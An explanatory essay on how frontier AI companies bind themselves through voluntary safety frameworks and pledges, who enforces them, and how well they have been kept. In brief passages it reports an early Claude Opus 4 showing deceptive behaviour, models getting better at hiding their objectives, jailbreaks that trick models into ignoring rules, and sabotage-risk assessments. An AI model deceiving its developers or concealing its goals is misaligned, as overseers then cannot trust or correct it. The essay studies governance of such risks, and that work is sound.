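# Self-binding by frontier AI companies: what voluntary strict rules can and cannot govern

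## What frontier AI companies have promised, and what self-binding means

Self-binding means a company adopts a rule that limits its future choices and that no law requires. Since 2023, developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have published policies that fit this definition. They promise to test new models for dangerous abilities and to hold a model back if they cannot reduce the danger. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them. Some companies have also urged competitors to adopt similar rules and hoped that governments would build on them.

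### The basic terms

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. The category is relative, so a company can drop out of it if its models stop improving while other companies' models advance.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that one or more companies make without legal obligation. Many such promises bind very little. A company that promises to support safety research, for example, gives up no option it was likely to want. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a stronger set of protocols that the company is "unilaterally adopting", including a commitment to pause work on more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures fall behind. This is self-binding in the full sense, because it rules out going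 ahead when the company may well want to.

Frontier AI companies bind themselves mostly through safety frameworks, which are published policies for finding and managing severe risks from their models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other developers have followed, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies.

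A typical framework centres on the if-then commitment, a promise to apply set safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated level of capability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives an example. If a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer may also store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. The storage condition matters because anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can undo its training to refuse dangerous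 requests.

Part of the appeal of this form is political. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who don't expect them at all can agree to the same commitment, because the second group expects it to require little beyond testing.

The "if" in such a promise is a capability threshold, the level of model ability that triggers the commitment. One threshold in Anthropic's first policy was a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of tasks that tested whether a model could gather resources and keep itself running without human help. Few thresholds are defined by a number like this. Weapons thresholds can't be tested directly, because that would mean asking novices to build a weapon, so labs use substitutes, often questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but a good score doesn't establish that a model has crossed it.

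### Four arrangements that look alike

There are four ways a company can end up following rules it helped write. They differ in who can change the rules and who can punish a breach.

In the simplest case, a company binds itself with rules that it can later loosen. Anthropic's own log shows eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Some made small clarifications, and one was a complete rewrite. *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, already lists a ninth. Outsiders can compare the versions and complain about changes, but they have no vote on them.

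A joint pledge is a voluntary commitment that several companies sign together, often with a government as host. No signatory can change the shared text alone, though any of them can ignore it without legal penalty. These pledges have become more common. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes as a four-point plan. That December, LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported ten further principles.

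An industry body with power over its members goes further, because someone other than the company can judge and discipline it. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers and can fine them or bar them from the business. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet, but OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the largest companies were working on one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan reported that the labs had at first wanted federal oversight instead (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

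In the remaining arrangement, the law enforces rules that companies write for themselves. The legislature requires each developer to have a safety framework but leaves much of the content to the developer. California, New York and the European Union have all moved in this direction. Anthropic meets these legal requirements through separate public documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two documents from the same company can therefore cover much the same risks but have very different legal standing.

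### From the White House to Seoul

The first major promises came as a joint pledge. In July 2023 several companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies promised to:

1. test their models, with outside experts as well as their own staff, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability of a model to copy itself;
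2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against thieves and disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to tell whether audio or images came from an AI system;
6. publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
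8. build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading systems at the time. A company had to test its model and report the results, but the commitments contained no stopping rule and did not specify what the company should do if the results were alarming.

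Both sides treated the arrangement as temporary. The companies intended their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The arrangement would therefore continue until Congress or an agency acted.

Two months later, one company adopted the missing stopping rule. Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, drawing on ideas from ARC Evals, the research group now called METR. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 covers systems that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities, but not reliably enough to be of practical use. Anthropic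 placed its own Claude 2 at this level. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it shows early signs of the autonomy that the 50% test measured.

Each level brings stricter duties. For level 3, Anthropic promised security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights. It also promised not to release such a model if expert testers, trying hard to misuse it, found any meaningful risk of catastrophe. In announcing the policy, Anthropic (2023) contrasted this with a promise only to run the tests, which is roughly what the White House commitments had asked for. The company would pause if its ability to build models outran its ability to meet these duties. Little was known about level 4, the hardest part of the promise, so Anthropic openly left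 it undefined and promised to write the definition before training any level 3 model.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The company would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. It encouraged others in the industry to adopt similar approaches. The second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, keeps the if-then form but makes release depend on a judgement, since a model that reaches the "High" threshold stays unreleased until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

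Google DeepMind released its version on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability Levels", the lowest levels of ability at which a model could play a part in severe harm, and early warning tests that should detect when a model is approaching one. As the Carnegie Endowment primer noted, this first version, unlike the other two policies, did not tie specific safeguards to each level, so the company would decide case by case. If a model came close to a level before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which is a looser promise than a pause. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a third version, which added harmful manipulation to the risks it covered. In April 2026, the company added a lower tier of thresholds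 to catch less extreme dangers sooner.

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea opened a summit in Seoul with a second joint pledge. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and the UK government added more organisations to the list in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeat the eight White House promises almost item by item, as existing best practice, and add a requirement that each signatory publish its own safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable", explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do as a model came near them. The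 signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold.

The companies made the Seoul pledge jointly, but most of it is a promise by each company to bind itself. The signatories set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", so one company could keep the pledge with much looser thresholds than another. Signatories may also change their approach later if they explain why in public, and may withhold sensitive commercial details where the harm from disclosure would outweigh the benefit to society. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had yet to publish a framework.

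### Why AI raises the question of voluntary rules

In most industries that could cause mass harm, the state sets the safety rules and companies comply. Frontier AI companies instead began by writing their own, partly because they hold much of the relevant knowledge. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield remarked in the UK government's release announcing the Seoul pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks of frontier models. The labs build the models, see them first and have developed many of the tests. Yet Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years of its policy, admitted that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models by then passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk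 was low, but the same tests could not establish that it was high. Slower laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the trials ended. A legislator writing a precise threshold into a statute would face the same difficulty with less information.

Another reason for self-binding is speed, since a company can revise its own policy in weeks. In remarks for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Anthropic compared AI development to a car industry in which each new model might develop a dangerous power that nobody had designed, such as a rocket boost. When the company wrote its first policy that autumn, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026 they were browsing the web, running code and carrying out long tasks by themselves, while safety had, in Anthropic's view, "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level"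 in the United States.

Both points favour letting companies write the first rules, but there is reason to doubt that those rules will be strict enough, because most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. Anthropic's first policy defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI's definition was similar. Anthropic likened its policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before sale, "which ultimately benefits customers", but the comparison holds only in part. People who buy an unsafe car are in danger themselves and can choose another make, whereas people killed by a pathogen that a stranger made with an AI model's help may never have used the model. Customers will therefore press a lab for less safety than the public needs, and the lab has to make up the difference out of conviction or fear of scandal,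 lawsuits or regulation.

One of the three questions this raises is whether strict voluntary rules can replace law. The White House assumed in 2023 that they could not. So did the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the Seoul pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". But according to Duball's account of the September 2026 accord, the United States is staying with self-regulation for its major developers.

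Another question is whether voluntary strict rules can lead to laws. Anthropic hoped from the start that policies like its own might become industry standards or inform legislation, and in its 2026 review it credited them with helping to shape the new rules in California, New York and Europe. Voluntary rules could also forestall laws, which means that proposed laws are weakened or delayed because companies have already acted voluntarily. A legislature that sees sixteen signatures on a pledge, for example, may decide to postpone legislation.

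The last question is whether a company can keep a strict rule that its rivals decline to adopt. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which competition pushes companies to match one another's stronger safety practices. To guard against a race to the bottom, its first policy also barred the company from judging that a model added less danger because competitors' models already posed the same danger. By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that some safeguards it had expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Version 3.0 of the policy therefore separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from a more ambitious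 set it recommends for the whole industry.

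## What makes a company's promise hard to break

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the classic account of commitment, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a promise is credible when the person who makes it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Good intentions are not enough, because other people cannot see them and they may change. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, but both know that he will have no reason to once he is free. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to some act that would ruin him if it came out. The kidnapper could then safely let him go, because he could reveal the confession if the victim talked.

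Schelling found the same logic in company law. The right to be sued lets a company make promises that other people believe, even though it sounds like a burden. Lenders and customers deal with the company partly because they can take it to court if it cheats them.

Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a promise and lose L if someone proved the breach, which has probability p. The company should expect to lose by breaking the promise if p × L is greater than G. For a frontier lab, G can be very large. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) gave Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If holding back a model cost Anthropic a tenth of that revenue, G would be about $1.7 billion. If the chance of proving a breach were one in five, L would have to exceed $8 billion to deter it.

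That loss can be a loss of trust rather than a fine. Schelling observed that people often keep agreements because they want others to trust them in later ones, and a lab expects to make many more promises to governments, customers and recruits. But he also noted that enforcement needs an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. Under a voluntary safety framework, the company usually decides for itself whether it has kept its promise.

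### Who decides at each stage

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two main versions between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic replaced version 1.0 with version 2.0 in October 2024 and made two small revisions to the new version the following spring.

Anthropic itself wrote the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.0, a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Reasonable people could disagree about how much help is significant. Anthropic could also change the thresholds as it learned more. In March 2025, according to its changelog, it split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the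 higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

Anthropic's staff also ran most of the tests, with some help from outside experts. A tester who lets a model reason step by step, or make many attempts and keep the best, will usually find more ability than one who accepts its first answer. When the company reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out these basic techniques. The company itself judged the risk of having seriously underrated its models to be low.

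Under version 2.0, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. They reported the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The officer also settled questions about what the policy meant. From October 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder like the chief executive, so two founders made the main decisions.

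If the company could not put the required safeguards in place at once, the same two people could approve temporary measures that they judged to give the same assurance. Version 1.0 had contained a more drastic exception, for an emergency in which a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Anthropic said it might then loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments. The company also planned to adjust safeguards for some customers, such as safety testers, after checking who they were and what they wanted to do.

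Version 1.0 required Anthropic to pause training if safeguards still fell short. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would withdraw a released model that it could not make safe enough and replace it with a weaker one. No outsider could order either step. Anthropic never announced such a pause, and in February 2026 it removed the duty to pause.

The board had to approve any amendment to the text. The directors had to consult the trust first but did not need its consent, and the company had to publish the new wording before it took effect. The publication requirement was probably the firmest constraint in the procedure because it made any secret change a breach, though the company could still change the text openly within the rules.

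The first-year review shows how easily a company can turn a missed duty into a new rule. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, said the delay had produced better tests, and extended the interval to six months. It had also promised that its tests would include a safety margin, so a model that passed would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in the computing behind it. In one field the tests were not designed to establish this margin, and Anthropic concluded that nobody yet knew how to predict it with confidence. Anthropic acknowledged this in its new policy. Both changes may well have been sensible, but the company itself found the shortfalls, judged that they posed minimal risk, and wrote the remedy.

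### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

The clearest test of the policy came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. In one Anthropic experiment, volunteers drafted plans for obtaining a biological weapon, and those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it said it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

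Anthropic treated its uncertainty as a reason to act, though a company looking for a way out could have used the same results to argue that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. The safeguards took real work. They centred on classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers and block material that could help someone build a weapon. The plans also included slower checks of past conversations and rapid repairs when users found a "jailbreak", a way of tricking the model into ignoring its rules. The company also planned to require more than one person to authorise access to the model's weights. Anthropic later credited the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers and called it an "internal forcing function", meaning that staff had to treat the safeguards as conditions of launch.

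But Anthropic also changed the rule just before it had to meet it. ASL-3 required the company to protect its model weights against theft, and until May the only insiders this requirement did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's influence. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders in general. It called the revision minor. The company may have drafted the original standard too broadly, or it may have been unable to meet it in time. Outsiders could see the new wording but could not tell which explanation was right.

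Anthropic also said afterwards that it had met ASL-3 at reasonable cost. In Schelling's terms, the gain from breaking the promise (G) was modest. The episode is therefore better evidence that the policy could direct work inside the company than that it could make the company hold back a valuable model.

Uncertainty led to a different result in February 2026, when Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower threshold for AI research. The company said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", but it determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The company published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised a few months earlier, so the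 practical difference may have been small. But the two decisions show that the policy left the people applying it to decide what to do with an unclear result.

### Staff

Employees are the most likely to notice a quiet breach. They can complain inside the company, resign, or speak publicly, and a lab that used its safety policy to help recruit them has reason to fear all three. This pressure can arise without any legal event, as long as employees know what the company promised and believe it is doing something else.

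Anthropic tried to make such complaints easier. Under version 2.0, staff could report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that added channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

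Staff at other labs have used their power to resign and criticize the company publicly. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His departure embarrassed the company but did not stop a release.

Employees showed far greater power in November 2023, when they opposed OpenAI's board. The directors had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety, so the affair did not test a safety promise directly. But it did show that employees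 can overturn a decision the board had the legal right to make. Staff at a successful lab usually own shares in it, so a long pause would cost both them and the company money.

### Boards and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Directors, unlike employees, can order a company to keep its word. Whether they will depends on who chooses them and what the law lets them consider. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how this differs from an ordinary company. Directors of an ordinary company who distrusted Musk would still have had to accept a high enough offer, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation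 could have considered more than the price.

The public benefit corporation form permits directors to put safety ahead of profit but hardly compels them to. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders sue over a failure to balance these interests. In a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million worth was about 24,000 shares. People whom a dangerous model might harm cannot sue on this ground. Courts also generally defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal stake in it. There seems to be no public case of anyone suing a frontier lab under this provision.

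Anthropic's more unusual device is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees elect four of the seven directors. The trust has held the right to elect all four since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors.

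Anthropic's October 2026 filing set out how this power would fit with a stock market listing. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explained that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The founders lose the share if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. Amazon and Google hold large stakes but generally have no vote, and public shareholders can rarely change an outcome. Investors would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to drop a costly safety rule.

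The arrangement does much less to stop the founders from dropping such a rule themselves. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, describes an exception that applies to only one of the trust's four seats. If the trust picks a director for that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. In a serious dispute, then, the trust would be sure of three seats and the founders of three, and the employees would choose the seventh director. Mowshowitz similarly concluded that founders and staff together could overrule the trust.

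An empty seat can have much the same effect. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous guide to the company's charter before the listing, loops (2026) pointed out that one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May 2026. That left three directors on each side, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. The trust was entitled to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which would give its directors a chance to object. But the trust's governing agreement was still unpublished in early October, so outsiders could not check what else the trustees could do.

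It is also unclear whether the decision to release a dangerous model would reach the directors. The board has a safety and risk committee, but Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the filing to refer such decisions to the board. The trust has appointed directors, but there is no public sign that it has removed one or blocked a model. The trust also did not stop the company from dropping its duty to pause.

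At OpenAI, the chief executive or a deputy normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. But under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit that controls the company can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. OpenAI cannot rewrite that agreement on its own, as it can its safety framework, because the agreement is with a state official. The committee's independence is less certain, because many of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not. There appears to be no public record of the committee halting a release.

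### Outside reviewers

Outside review can raise p, the chance that someone can prove a breach. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission a check roughly once a year on whether it had followed its procedures. The current policy requires outside experts, in certain circumstances, to review the company's risk reports with few or no deletions and publish their assessment. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its models did not yet meet the conditions for required review, though it had begun trials.

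At first, Anthropic alone would have chosen these reviewers. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to approve the choice and request a review itself, which makes it harder for the company to pick a friendly reviewer. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, could detect more than these reviewers.

Reviewers can object to a company's decision but cannot overrule it. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic published that advice, said it had since largely fixed the problem, and released the finished model. The review evidently had some influence, and publishing the advice let outsiders judge the company's response.

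Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, used a three-part test of accountability: outsiders must be able to observe what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost found all three in the American regulation of medical devices, where the Food and Drug Administration can order a recall or withdraw permission to sell. Outside review of a voluntary framework provides the observation and part of the justification, but an outsider seeking consequences has to turn to the courts or to a regulator with powers of its own.

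### Consumer-protection law

American law already punishes companies for breaking some voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under federal consumer-protection law. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. Only the FTC can enforce this federal rule, but state attorneys general have similar powers, and some state laws let consumers sue.

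Privacy policies show how a voluntary statement can gain legal force. Facebook told users that they could keep their information private, and the FTC alleged that the company then let others see that information. Facebook settled and accepted a binding order in 2012. Seven years later it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

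A lab that claimed to have tested a model when it had not, or to have safeguards that did not exist, could face a similar case. Other breaches would be harder to pursue. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and someone who subscribes to a chatbot for help with spreadsheets may not care how well the company guards against bioweapons. If a threshold was ambiguous, the lab could also argue that it had honestly judged the model to fall below it.

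The law also does little to stop a company from openly changing a promise. A promise about the future is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or if it keeps advertising the promise after abandoning it. A lab that publishes an amendment before acting on it usually hasn't misled anyone about its current rules. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023, but it asked about data security and false statements that ChatGPT made about people. Neither the FTC nor any state appears to have brought a case against a frontier lab for breaking its safety framework.

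### Investors' claims

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which greatly increased the number of people who might sue it over a misleading statement. American securities law gives them two main routes. Someone who bought shares issued in the offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration documents without proving that the company intended to deceive. Investors who traded the shares can sue over later statements under a rule against fraud, but they have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring its own cases.

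Investors have already used the fraud rule against Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. They accused the company of telling them that its risks had not materially changed when executives already knew of a software flaw that exposed Google+ users' data. An appeals court let the central claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million in 2024. The case did not involve AI, but the same reasoning would apply to a lab that described a safety failure as a mere possibility after it had happened.

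These claims compensate investors for financial losses, so investors can recover for a broken safety promise only if it costs them money. If a lab skipped a test, released a profitable model early and saw its shares rise, its investors would have nothing to recover, however great the danger to everyone else. A suit becomes likely after an accident or a leak drives the share price down. The prospect of a suit may still deter a company from lying about its safeguards.

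It may also encourage the company to promise less. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further warning that the company's ability to measure its models' alignment, meaning how far they behave as their makers intend, "may decline as a result". Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow development unless the rest of the industry did too.

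Such warnings inform investors honestly, but they also make it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but as ABC News noted, the words did not bind the company to anything. A court could much more easily judge whether a company had broken a precise promise to pause, which is one reason a listed company's lawyers might advise against making one.

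## How well companies have kept their promises

Precise promises are easier to check than vague ones, but few outsiders can check either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, reports only limited outside assessment of whether developers follow their safety frameworks. Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard audit exists. Researchers have mostly had to work from the companies' own documents.

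### The White House commitments

The most detailed compliance study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scores all 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments from July 2023 onwards, dividing the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, has three indicators: whether the company stores its weights securely, has a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits access to staff who need it.

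A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The July group had two more months to publish something, but both groups had at least 15. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Some of the later signatories barely develop models of their own, so a promise to guard model weights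 made little sense for them.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results section. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the score tables but is listed in the text among the companies with zero. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

These low scores probably exaggerate the failure, because they count silence as a breach. Companies never promised to publish their security arrangements, and a detailed description could help a thief. They also have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, because the model is their product. But bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, only work if outsiders know about them, so silence is fairly good evidence that a company wasn't offering one. Companies averaged 34% on the bug bounty commitment, and half scored zero.

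A different method gave similar results. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on testing and on watermarks, which mark content as AI-made, but less on sharing information and on reports from outsiders.

Vague wording in a commitment can inflate a company's score. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported after the first year that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told the publication that even a bounty with such gaps "arguably complies with the commitment". Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for their bounties. The programmes may have improved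 by then, but a yes-or-no score doesn't measure how much a bounty covers.

OpenAI also received full marks for testing its models. But Transformer cited a *Washington Post* report that the company had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a single week before the model's release in May 2024. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

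Companies scored highest, with an average of 92%, on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-made audio and images. But half the companies made no models that produce such content and got most or all of their points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but companies that sell models will do that anyway. All 16 also got a point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

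### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

The White House study measures what companies disclosed doing, while *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, measures how much they promised. Its 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. SaferAI scored each of the 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

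Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI's at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere's came last at 8%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, but a company could score 54% by adopting the best existing provision for each criterion from the 12 frameworks.

The frameworks were strongest on procedure. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how the company would decide whether to go ahead with a model. The frameworks were much weaker on what should determine that decision. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and nine scored zero on looking for unidentified risks. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

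Anthropic's 34% measures the strength of its framework, not the share of its promises that it kept. A company could score 8% while fully following a weak framework, or ignore a strong one without losing a point. SaferAI gives xAI as an example of the second problem. The company released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits, although its framework promised to share such results.

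Strong commitments may also be easy for some companies to write. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. One explanation SaferAI offers is that these companies face less pressure to act on what they write. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped write, came third with 24% and promises an outside audit every year.

Ranking companies by how many promises they broke could put the company with the vaguest promises first. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, it broke its policy only because the policy set a deadline. A company that had promised to test "as appropriate" could have waited another year without breaking its promise. To judge a company fairly, one has to know both how much it promised and how much of that it did.

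### The 2026 scorecards

The newest broad scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), mixes these two questions with several others. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July. The index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents, test results and companies' survey answers up to 3 June. Seven experts graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators.

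In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic received a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4), OpenAI a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind a C (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's best grade was a B+ for sharing information. No company scored above a D+ in "existential safety", which concerns plans for preventing a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

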